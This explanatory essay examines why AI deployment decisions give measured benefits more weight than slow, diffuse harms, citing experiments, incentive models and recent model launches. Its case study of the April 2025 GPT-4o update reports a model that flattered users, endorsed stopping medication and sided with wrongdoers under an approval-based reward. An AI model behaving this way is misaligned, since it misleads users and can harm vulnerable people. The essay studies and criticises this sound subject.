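# Why decisions to deploy AI give measured benefits more weight than diffuse and delayed harms

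## What a deployment decision weighs

A deployment decision is the choice to release, buy, approve or keep using an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or to hold it back. When AI companies, hospitals, schools and public agencies make these decisions, most of their evidence concerns benefits, such as test scores, hours saved, user ratings and revenue. Evidence about some kinds of harm arrives much later, or never. People who use a system for years may lose a skill, see less of one another, or come to rely on the same few sources as everybody else, and no one will have measured these effects by the time the system launches. Decision-makers may therefore give the benefits too much weight, but showing that they do requires separate evidence, because some feared harms could prove slight once studied and many benefits also go unmeasured.

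Decision-makers have different information depending on their role. The developer of a large model has scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme), feedback from a limited group of early users, reports from outside testers and a sales forecast. A hospital that wants software to read scans has a price, the vendor's accuracy studies, which often come from other hospitals, and perhaps a few weeks' pilot on its own wards. A regulator has mainly what the applicant submits. In the United States, most AI medical devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. That comparison covers the device's performance, and the regulator learns little from it about how ten years of use will affect radiologists.

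Keeping a system in use is also a decision, and it could be the best informed one, because slow effects have had time to appear, but only if someone has looked for them. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay on AI oversight in Issues in Science and Technology, draws on a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The agency gathered the views of experts in government, industry and universities, and found that far more resources and attention go into assessing systems before release than into monitoring them afterwards. Monitoring after release still lacks validated methods and even a common vocabulary.

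### Legible benefits, diffuse harms, delayed harms

The word "legible" comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, who argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that governments simplify a society in order to tax and administer it. Fixed surnames, land registers and standard weights let an official in the capital read from a ledger what previously only the villagers knew. In Scott's opening example, foresters in Prussia and Saxony wanted to predict timber yields, so from the late eighteenth century they replaced mixed woodland with even rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, which a clerk could count. The first generation of trees grew very well. The damage became plain only after about a century, when the second generation did markedly worse, partly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth, dead wood and mix of species that kept the soil fertile.

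A legible benefit is a gain that existing measurements quickly record as a number, though that number can still be wrong. For example, OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that several standard benchmarks had accidentally ended up in the training data. According to Issues in Science and Technology, such contamination makes it hard to tell real improvement from familiarity with the questions.

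A diffuse harm is small for each person but falls on many. If a change to an email program takes an extra half a minute a day from each of 100 million users, together they lose about 830,000 hours daily, but nobody complains about losing half a minute. A delayed harm appears long after the use that caused it. A harm can have one property without the other. The email harm is diffuse but immediate, whereas a worker who breathes in asbestos may develop a lethal cancer thirty or forty years later, which is a delayed but severe harm. Many of the harms people fear from AI are both diffuse and delayed, so there is no striking case for anyone to report, and it is hard to connect any case with its cause.

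A cognitive harm is the loss of a mental ability. For example, a driver who has followed a navigation app's spoken directions for ten years may be unable to cross his own city when his phone battery dies. A social harm affects people's dealings with one another, as when a student takes her worries to a chatbot every evening and, without ever deciding to, stops calling her sister. An epistemic harm damages what people know or their ability to find out. If everyone in an office asks the same assistant the same question and gets the same slightly wrong answer, colleagues who check with one another will find only agreement. In each case, the benefit can be measured quickly, as minutes saved on the journey, the student's rating of the conversation, or the time it took to get an answer.

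### How researchers measure a slow effect

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the navigation app weakens drivers' sense of direction. She could run a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. She recruits 1,000 new drivers, tosses a coin for each, gives one group the app and the other paper maps for a year, and then asks everyone to find an address unaided. Since the coin toss alone decided who got the app, a difference too large to be luck must come from the app. An A/B test applies the same logic inside a product. A company gives a new version to randomly chosen users and compares their behaviour with that of the rest. Companies often run these tests for days or weeks and score them on data their servers already record, such as clicks, so even a sound A/B test can miss a slow effect.

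People may be unwilling to use paper maps for a year, so the researcher might instead run a cohort study, following people who use the app and people who do not for several years and comparing what happens to them. These groups are not randomly assigned. People with a poor sense of direction probably use the app most, and they would get lost more often than others even if the app did them no harm. This distortion is called confounding. It occurs when something affects both the exposure and the outcome, and so creates a false link between them, or exaggerates or hides a real one. A natural experiment can sometimes avoid this problem. For example, if mobile coverage reached one valley three years before the next because of where engineers could lay a cable, drivers in the two valleys had different access to the app for a reason unrelated to their sense of direction.

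Whatever the design, the researcher must define exposure, meaning how much, how long and in what way a person has used the product. A commuter who glances at the traffic map and a courier who obeys every turn are both users, and grouping them together can hide an effect. She also needs enough drivers to have a good chance of detecting an effect if it exists, a chance statisticians call the study's power. Often she cannot wait for the outcome people care about, so she measures a surrogate outcome that is available sooner. For example, she might use a ten-minute map-reading test instead of waiting to see whether drivers get lost at the age of sixty. A count of harms also means little without its denominator, the number of people or uses behind it. Forty drivers steering into a river sounds alarming, but the rate is one in a thousand if they made 40,000 journeys and one in a hundred million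 if the total was four billion.

### Two launches in November 2026

On 9 November 2026 the AI developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same model with looser safeguards for approved organisations. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), reports that output is up to 30% faster than the previous version's and that the model took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. The product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists scores on 14 benchmarks, most of them beside competitors' scores. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, against 17.9% for its predecessor. On FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark, the score rose from 32.4% to 49.1%, while the price per unit of text fell by a fifth. Anthropic also reports a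 result on business workflows where Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat its model by 53.9% to 51.4%. All these benefits are highly legible. The benchmark scores are also surrogates for what a customer wants, which is useful work over months in a real firm.

Anthropic also quantifies acute misuse, meaning serious harm that somebody could soon do with the model on purpose, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Many Fable users who ask about biology or cybersecurity get an answer from a less capable model, and the company retains data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Its system card, the document on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a model, includes an exercise in which people used Mythos 5.2 on demanding scientific scenarios. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria),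 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in a scenario about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, although no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

These figures are less reliable than they look because participants and graders were estimating how the work would have gone without the model, which a randomised trial would have let them observe. The figures also don't settle the decision. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of the company's next threshold for biological risk, but he asks what score would have crossed it and calls such assessments "ultimately" a matter of "vibes". He rejects the company's conclusion about the model's capacity for autonomous AI research, citing an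 estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI already speeds up such research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

Anthropic's product page has no figures for slow effects on users or society. Readers cannot learn from it whether people who hand over days of work to the model keep their own skills. Mowshowitz's outline of the system card has 37 headings, from biological threats to the model's own welfare, and none names an effect on users' skills, relationships or knowledge. However, he concentrates on what is new, so this is only weak evidence that the card omits such effects.

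OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November followed a similar pattern. The company's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better professional documents, coding and computer use at lower cost. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for the other two, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

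The timing of that launch matters as much as the ratings, because it limited which harms testers could find. SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological risk, received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It found that an early variant, with the surrounding filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. (Versions with the full production safeguards refused throughout.) SecureBio reported this acute risk, and before the public release OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request. In the 22 days between SecureBio's first access and the release, no tester could have observed a loss of skill that takes a school year to develop. OpenAI could have looked for one only among users of earlier models.

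OpenAI does test for something closer to a slow harm. In October 2025 it introduced an "emotional reliance" evaluation for GPT-5, in which a language model checks replies against the company's policy on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, compliance rose from 50% to 97% with that month's update. The score measures replies as a surrogate for their effects on readers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) both include mental-health benchmarks with simulated users, which can't show whether real users lose touch with their friends.

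The company has also studied real users, and estimated that 0.15% of those active in a given week show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, as Windows Central reports. Even that small share amounts to 150,000 people for every 100 million weekly users. But the estimate has no comparison group, so nobody can tell from it whether the chatbot caused the attachment, or whether these people are worse off than they would otherwise have been.

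### When a benefit counts for too much

Anthropic and OpenAI both gave measured gains more weight than unmeasured harms in their launches, and they were right to do so if those harms are slight. Decision-makers give easily measured benefits too much weight only if they would have decided differently had someone measured the benefits and harms equally well. That requires measuring both with similar precision, for long enough to detect each effect, and on the outcomes people care about.

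A hospital might try out a tool for drafting discharge letters and find, in a six-week trial, that it saves each doctor forty minutes a day. Some consultants worry that junior doctors who never write a letter will stop thinking their cases through, but nobody has figures, and the hospital buys the tool. Its managers would give up the time saved to avoid one extra serious misdiagnosis per thousand patients. If a good study five years later finds that the tool causes one per twenty thousand, they would have bought it even with that figure, so they didn't overweight the time saved, although they decided without an estimate of the harm. If the study instead finds three per thousand, they would have declined the tool, and it is fair to say they gave the measured benefit too much weight.

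The test holds the managers' values fixed and changes only what they know, which separates overweighting from a problem of incentives. A company might launch with full knowledge of the harm because it keeps the revenue and others bear the harm. Better measurement alone will not fix that problem.

One decision that better measurement would reverse does not show a general tilt towards measured benefits, because anyone who decides under uncertainty will sometimes err in either direction. A regulator who keeps a diagnostic tool off the market after one notorious mistake may be weighing a visible harm against benefits that nobody counted, such as tumours that doctors would have found earlier. If there is a tilt towards measured benefits, measuring benefits and harms equally well would overturn a larger share of approvals than of refusals. The claim fails if long studies keep finding slow effects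 too small to change the decision, or if decision-makers already allow enough for what they cannot measure, for instance by releasing a system to a few users first.

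## Why measured results outweigh unmeasured ones

People tend to favour the option that does better on whichever attribute is given as a number, even when they know as much about the other attribute. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios et al., 2024) calls this "quantification fixation" and reports 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 participants. Participants chose between two options, each better on one attribute. They saw one attribute, selected at random, as a number and the other as words, symbols or a bar.

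In one experiment, 1,000 people chose between a three-star hotel at $100 a night and a five-star hotel at $400. Half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars, and the other half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of dollar signs. Of those who saw the prices as numbers, 33.0% chose the five-star hotel, compared with 51.6% of those who saw the ratings as numbers.

Another experiment more closely resembled a manager's decision. Two thousand people chose which of two software engineers to promote. One was more likely to advance in the firm (95% against 80%), and the other was more likely to stay (90% against 70%). Participants received a key to the verbal descriptions of these probabilities, so they all knew that "almost certain" meant 95%.

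| What participants saw as a number | Share who promoted the engineer likelier to advance |
|---|---|
| Neither attribute | 32.7% |
| Both attributes | 27.9% |
| Only the chance of advancing | 44.2% |
| Only the chance of staying | 21.8% |

The first two results do not differ significantly. The distortion came from mixing formats, and putting both attributes in the same form removed it.

The effect persisted when money was at stake. Participants who hired another online worker for a trivia quiz, and earned five cents for each of that worker's correct answers, again gave more weight to whichever test score was given as a number. Some relied too much on the less predictive score and earned 6% less as a result. Among 602 adults representative of the US population, the share donating to one of two charities rose from 25.9% to 56.0% when that charity's stronger attribute was the numerical one.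 The effects in the main experiments ranged from about 0.25 to 0.62 on Cohen's h, a measure of the gap between two percentages on which 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. A test with advertisements on Facebook and Instagram drew only 236 people instead of the planned 1,000, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Chang and colleagues attribute much of the effect to how easily people can compare numbers. When they replaced scores such as 75/100 with equal but awkward ones such as 51/68, people no longer gave the numerical attribute extra weight. The effect was stronger in people who felt comfortable with numbers, but actual skill with numbers made no detectable difference. If that carries over to companies, managers who work from dashboards all day may be more prone to the error than their colleagues.

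Most participants were online workers who earned about 32 cents for two minutes' work, whereas a hospital board has weeks and can ask for advice. The experiments also gave people equal information about both attributes, but a deployment decision may involve a number on one side and only someone's worry on the other, as when OpenAI weighed good user tests against expert testers' unease before its April 2025 GPT-4o update. Giving less weight to a vague worry can be reasonable, so the experiments isolate only the part of the preference for measured results that comes from format.

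### Numbers that people cannot judge

A number has little influence if people can't tell whether it is good or bad. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) asked 112 students what salary they would offer a programmer. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in a language called KY. The other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports the average offers. Students who saw both candidates offered slightly more to the experienced one, $33,200 against $31,200. Those who saw only one candidate offered $26,800 to the experienced programmer and $32,700 to the one with high grades. They knew what a 4.9 meant but couldn't tell whether 70 programs was a lot.

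Hsee calls this property evaluability, meaning how easily someone can judge an attribute's value without a comparison. A little context can make an attribute easier to evaluate. In an experiment that Hsee and colleagues describe, 294 students rated a university applicant based on her score on an unfamiliar exam. With no information about the scale, students who saw a score of 1,100 gave her 5.1 out of 10 on average, and those who saw 1,400 gave her 5.8. When students knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best, the average ratings were 3.0 and 8.3.

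Deployment decisions are often about whether to accept a single product, so evaluability matters a great deal. Anthropic printed most of its benchmark scores for Claude Fable 5.2 beside competitors' scores, so a customer can see at once which are good. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened attachment to ChatGPT, but without a comparison group, readers can't tell whether that is high, just as the students couldn't tell whether 70 KY programs was a lot. Researchers who want a measured harm to affect deployment decisions must therefore also publish what level is normal and what level would be alarming.

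People who judge options one at a time can even value the worse one more highly. Hsee (1998) found that they valued a dinner set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. Broken pieces are easy to judge, but few people know how many pieces a good set should have. The preference reversed when people saw the two sets together.

### Rewards for the measured task

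Decision-makers may neglect a harm they know matters because their pay depends on something else. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out when this happens in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, starting from a dispute about teachers' pay. Supporters of bonuses for pupils' test scores expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and to concentrate on the basic skills in the test.

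The same model can describe a product manager at an AI company who divides her effort between improving a launch metric (t₁) and checking for slow harms (t₂). Her employer values both but can observe only the metric, which equals t₁ plus random error. The employer pays her a fixed salary β plus a bonus of α for each unit of the metric.

The employee weighs her expected pay, αt₁ + β, against the unpleasantness of an uncertain income and the personal cost of her effort, C(t₁, t₂), where t₁ is effort on the metric and t₂ is effort on harm checks. She puts more effort into the metric until the personal cost of one more unit equals the bonus for it, ∂C/∂t₁ = α. She earns no bonus for harm checks, so she stops at the point where doing more would start to add to her personal cost, ∂C/∂t₂ = 0. She still does some because, in the model, people can enjoy their work up to a point. If her employer raises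 α, she puts more effort into the metric. If the two tasks compete for her time and energy, this makes each harm check more tiring, so she does fewer.

The employer sets α to maximise the total value of her work minus its costs, knowing how she will respond. In simplified notation, Holmstrom and Milgrom's solution is:

α = (B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + N)

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the metric, and B₂ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on harm checks. k is the amount of harm checking the employee gives up for each extra unit of effort on the metric. N is zero or more, and grows with the error in the metric and with the employee's dislike of risk.

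Suppose N is zero, an extra hour on the metric is worth $100, and each such hour displaces half an hour of harm checks. If harm checks are worth nothing, the best bonus is $100. If they are worth $120 an hour, the displaced half-hour costs the employer $60 and the best bonus falls to $40. If they are worth $200 an hour, the best bonus is zero, and above that the employer would do better to penalise success on the metric.

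A more extreme case arises when she finds an hour of either task equally tiring. Suppose she is content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and does not mind how she divides them. Her employer can ask for 30 hours on the metric and 10 on harm checks, and she will comply. If the employer adds any bonus for the metric, an hour on it pays more than an hour of checks, so she spends all her time on the metric and perhaps works 45 hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract then has no bonus, provided that the work is worth nothing without the unmeasured task. That condition fits their example of a home builder whose attention to detail nobody can measure. Many AI products don't meet it because they can earn a great deal without any study of slow harms, so the best contract for them in this model usually has a smaller bonus rather than none.

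Because the employer can't measure harm checks, it can't base a reward on them. It can only weaken the reward for measured work, which makes neglecting the checks less profitable. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer who can divide the work should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, with strong bonuses only for the first. An AI company could do this by having a separate team on fixed pay study slow harms. That team would also need some power over launches for its findings to affect them.

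Some business practices fit the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that fast-food franchisees pay at most 10% of sales in royalties and keep the rest, while managers of company-owned outlets typically receive no explicit bonus on sales or profit. The franchisee owns the outlet's long-term value and so has a reason to protect it, whereas a salaried manager with a large bonus might let the outlet run down. Electronics firms likewise tend to employ their own sales staff where individual sales are hard to measure. These patterns could have other causes, and they do not show how much unmeasured work people drop when bonuses rise. The model also does not establish that AI companies pay their staff this way.

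### How large a study has to be

Even a company that tries to find a slow harm can miss it, because detecting small effects requires very large studies. Researchers usually express an effect in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's results spread around the average. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, an effect of 0.5 standard deviations is 7.5 points, which a teacher might notice. An effect of 0.05 is three-quarters of a point, which nobody would notice in one person.

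*Sixteen S-squared over D-squared* (Lehr, 1992) gives a rule for how many people a trial with two groups needs. Detecting an effect of d standard deviations takes about 16/d² people per group. A trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, at which one in twenty trials of a treatment with no effect would appear to show one. An effect of 0.5 standard deviations therefore requires about 64 people per group, and an effect of 0.05 requires about 6,400.

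The 16 comes from a short calculation. If each group has n people, chance typically moves the difference between their averages by about √(2/n) standard deviations, which is called the standard error. Researchers count a difference as significant when it exceeds about two standard errors. For a study to find a significant difference four times in five, the true effect, d, has to be about 2.84 standard errors, so d = 2.84 × √(2/n). Solving for n gives roughly 16/d². Since d is squared, an effect half as large needs four times as many people.

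Suppose a company plans a trial of an AI tutor to detect a benefit of 0.5 standard deviations, and recruits 64 students per group. If the tutor also lowers some other ability by 0.05 standard deviations, the trial has only about a 6% chance of finding a significant difference in that ability, barely above the 5% chance if the tutor had no effect on it. The company could truthfully report a significant benefit and no significant harm, but a manager who read "no significant harm" as "no harm" would be concluding something the trial doesn't support.

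Trials are better at detecting benefits than harms because the people who plan them usually choose a trial's size to suit the benefit they expect. Small benefits are otherwise just as hard to detect as small harms. Onakpoya (2017), in *Rare adverse events in clinical trials*, notes that most trials of medicines have enough power to detect benefits but not adverse events. Researchers also do not always report recorded events that affect fewer than 2% of patients, or in some cases fewer than 5%.

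A study needs many participants to detect a rare but serious harm. If a harm affects one person in 10,000, the chance that n people all escape it is 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 30,000. A study therefore has to follow about 30,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing even one case. For a harm that affects one person in 1,000, it has to follow about 3,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the required number is about three divided by the risk.

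In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) told surgeons who were reporting operations without a single complication that the true risk could still be as high as 3/n after n patients. A hospital that tries an AI tool on 300 patients and sees no injuries has therefore not ruled out an injury rate of one in a hundred.

These figures apply to harms that rarely occur without the product. Loneliness and poor judgement have many other causes, so a researcher must show that they have become more common. By Lehr's rule, detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1% in the share of people affected takes about 166,000 people per group.

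Effects too small for most studies to find can be very large in total. If a product has a billion users and seriously harms one in 10,000, it harms 100,000 people. If it lowers everyone's score on some ability by 0.05 standard deviations, and scores follow a bell curve, about 2.8 million more people fall below the score that only 2.3% were below before.

Sample size is an obstacle for a school or a hospital, but much less of one for a company with millions of users, which could easily put 6,400 people in each group of an A/B test. The greater problem is that most such tests run for a short time and measure clicks. Having many users also doesn't correct confounding. If heavy users of a chatbot were already 0.1 standard deviations lonelier than other people, a cohort study of ten million would measure that gap very precisely, and researchers could mistake it for an effect of the chatbot twice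 as large as a true effect of 0.05.

### Who bears the harm, and when

Some of the people an AI system harms have no part in the decision to deploy it. If a student confides in a chatbot every evening and stops calling her sister, the student can at least cancel her subscription, but the sister isn't a customer and has no subscription to cancel. Economists call harm to someone outside a transaction an externality, and a company has little financial reason to measure it unless a law, a court or public anger makes the harm expensive for the company.

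In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why large groups of losers often fail to organise. Everyone in the group gains from a successful campaign whether or not they helped, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. A small group whose members each have a lot at stake has less of this problem. Suppose a feature earns one company $500 million a year and costs each of 100 million people the equivalent of $10. The total loss is $1 billion, twice the gain. But the company has good reason to spend millions defending the feature, and hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to recover $10.

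Olson's argument also applies to evidence. A $5 million study of the feature would be well worth its price to those 100 million people together, but none of them has a reason to pay for it alone. Harms of this kind may therefore go unmeasured even when measuring them is feasible and cheap. The argument has exceptions, since consumer and environmental groups do form, class actions combine small claims, and governments fund research. It is still a reason to expect that there will be some evidence about dispersed harms, but too little.

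Delay weakens the pressure further. If a company replaces its model every six months, a harm that takes two years to develop appears after four versions. Researchers who find it will have studied products that are no longer on sale, and the company can reasonably reply that the current version is different. The managers who approved the first version may have left. Companies also discount future costs. At 10% a year, a $100 million cost ten years away counts as about $39 million today.

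Better measurement can change who pays for a harm, although it would not remove these incentives on its own. Courts cannot easily award damages for a harm that nobody has estimated, and insurers cannot easily set a premium for it.

### When harms weigh too much

Decision-makers sometimes make the opposite error and give a harm too much weight, especially when it has a recognisable victim. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that one victim's story draws more empathy than statistics about multitudes. They cite Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), who found that people gave roughly twice as much to help one named, hungry girl as to relieve a famine described in figures. Hsee, Rottenstreich and Xiao (2005) add in *When Is More Better?* that people who judge by feeling rather than calculation become insensitive to magnitude. Someone who reads about a death linked to a chatbot may react much the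 same whether the product has ten thousand users or a billion. The same insensitivity can lead people to give too little weight to a slight harm to millions, which has no single victim.

People also blame others more readily for harm caused by acting than for harm caused by not acting. In experiments on hypothetical vaccines, Ritov and Baron found in 1990 that some people would refuse to vaccinate a child if the vaccine could kill, even when the disease was much more likely to. Officials have a similar reason to be cautious, since the victims of a harmful medicine can name the regulator who approved it, while nobody can identify the patients who died because approval was slow.

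A single visible accident can matter a great deal, and it can be hard to call the response excessive. In October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. One accident is weak evidence of a fleet's accident rate, but the state also accused Cruise of withholding information about the crash, which was a good reason to act whatever the rate.

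Decision-makers are most likely to give benefits too much weight when the harm is slight for each person, slow to appear and already common for other reasons, and when their own pay or budget depends on the benefit. They are most likely to give harm too much weight when it is sudden and plainly caused by the system, when the benefit is a statistical improvement with no identifiable beneficiary, and when they would be blamed for approving the system but gain little from its success. Companies more often face the first set of conditions and regulators the second, though a lawsuit or scandal can make a company as cautious as a regulator. Numbers can also add weight to harms as well as benefits. Chang and colleagues' findings suggest that an official with an exact count of injuries, but only patients' letters of thanks as evidence of benefit, would lean towards refusal.

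## The April 2025 ChatGPT update: good user tests against expert unease

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Four days later it began to withdraw the update because the model flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, which AI researchers call sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt uneasy about the model before the launch, but users in a small trial liked it, and the company gave their response more weight. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains how the company made that decision. Developers rarely describe a launch in such detail, but this is a company's account of its own mistake, and outsiders cannot check most of it.

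Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the replies that users reported. ChatGPT praised a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick", endorsed one person's decision to stop taking medication, and told another, who had also stopped and was hearing radio signals through the walls, that it was proud of them. These reports don't show how common such replies were. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the update, puts the number of weekly ChatGPT users at about 500 million, but neither that statement nor the later one gives the share of conversations that went wrong.

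The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday the model's behaviour was clearly a problem. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Changing the prompt is quick but affects behaviour less than retraining does. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

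### How approval became a reward

OpenAI updates a model like GPT-4o in two main steps. It first trains the model to imitate good answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, several reward signals score the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and their relative weights affect how the finished model behaves.

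The April update added a reward based on users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below an answer. OpenAI has not published the weights it used, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a woman asks whether to leave her job and sell candles. A frank answer scores 8 on the existing reward and 4 on the new one, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the new reward has a tenth of the total weight, the frank answer has the higher combined score, 7.6 to 5.4. If it has four tenths, the flattering answer has the higher combined score, 6.6 to 6.4, even though its score on the existing reward is still three points lower. This is what OpenAI meant when it said that the changes had weakened the main signal holding sycophancy in check.

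The thumbs data may not be the whole explanation. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that they did damage in combination. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' clicks, and that GPT-4o could too easily score well on it. He also wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. People click thumbs-down when an answer has frustrated them, but a thumbs-up may show only that they enjoyed reading the answer. It also comes about a year too early to show whether the candle-seller got good advice.

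### Which tests could stop the launch

Before the launch, the model went through four kinds of check:

- **Offline evaluations** scored it on fixed sets of tasks in mathematics, coding, conversation and personality.
- **Expert testing**, which staff called "vibe checks", had experienced model designers talk to it and look for faults that automatic tests might miss.
- **Safety evaluations** tested mainly whether it would help a malicious user do harm, and also how it answered questions about subjects such as suicide.
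- **A small A/B test** compared users' thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns.

OpenAI describes only the safety evaluations as able to block a launch. It also measured false statements and deception, but mostly to track progress. It had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's published rules for its models prohibited sycophancy. Researchers at OpenAI were studying emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but their work was not yet part of the launch review.

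The offline scores were good, and the A/B test suggested that users liked the model. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI considered whether to hold back a model with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the model, and a week later called that decision "the wrong call".

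Expert testers' unease is weak evidence if they feel uneasy about every second update and most of those updates turn out fine. OpenAI has not published a record of how often their unease proved justified. Lambert writes that new models often seem odd in ways that are hard to pin down, and that researchers, whose core skill is improving scores on good benchmarks, naturally trust a measurement over a gut feeling. Still, OpenAI could have waited a week while the testers worked out what was bothering them. It expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it would have lost little by waiting.

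By its own judgement, OpenAI gave the measured benefit too much weight. The evidence is imperfect because OpenAI reversed its decision amid public ridicule, so embarrassment may have contributed to the reversal as well as new information about harm. Nobody has published a full comparison of the update's benefits and harms. Lambert suggests that the withdrawn model may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate.

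### Why users liked the worse adviser

The A/B test missed the harm and may also have counted its cause as a benefit, because people tend to like an adviser who takes their side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on this, and the version published under the same title in the journal *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third.

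They first measured how often 11 widely used models flatter people. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions that included pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

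In the experiments, 2,405 Americans received advice about a dispute. Some got sycophantic advice, which endorsed their behaviour, and others got advice that disapproved of it. In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophantic advice, in points on a seven-point scale.

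| Experiment | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Rated quality of the advice | Intention to use the adviser again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the adviser's tone (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, varying whether the adviser was said to be human (801 people) | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own dispute, live chat (800 people) | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

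The last two columns resemble what a company records in an A/B test, and in all three experiments the adviser that left people less willing to make peace did better on both. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had received disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice. Whether the advice was warm or neutral in tone made no detectable difference to how far people's judgement shifted. People trusted the advice less when they thought it came from an AI, but it swayed them just as much.

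Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. Part of each gap may come from criticism making people more apologetic, rather than from flattery making them less so. In the third experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, and a person who was in the right may have had little to repair. The researchers also measured intentions straight after the advice and did not find out whether anyone later lost a friend.

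Even so, the experiments show that OpenAI could have measured this harm before launching. Judging by the published confidence interval, willingness to repair a real conflict fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation. By Lehr's rule, a trial with roughly 250 people in each group would usually detect a fall of that size, but OpenAI did not ask users about their conflicts in its A/B test.

### What became of the promise

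In its 2 May account, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality flaws, as reasons to block a launch. It would do so based on qualitative signals or proxy measurements, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch review.

Within four months of the update, OpenAI had turned a vague unease about sycophancy into a score, and had used such scores to train its new model. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% rarer among free users and 75% rarer among paying users. But a model trained to avoid the flattery a grader detects may still flatter in ways the grader misses, and Georgetown Law had reported experts' warnings about subtler sycophancy a week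 before the system card appeared.

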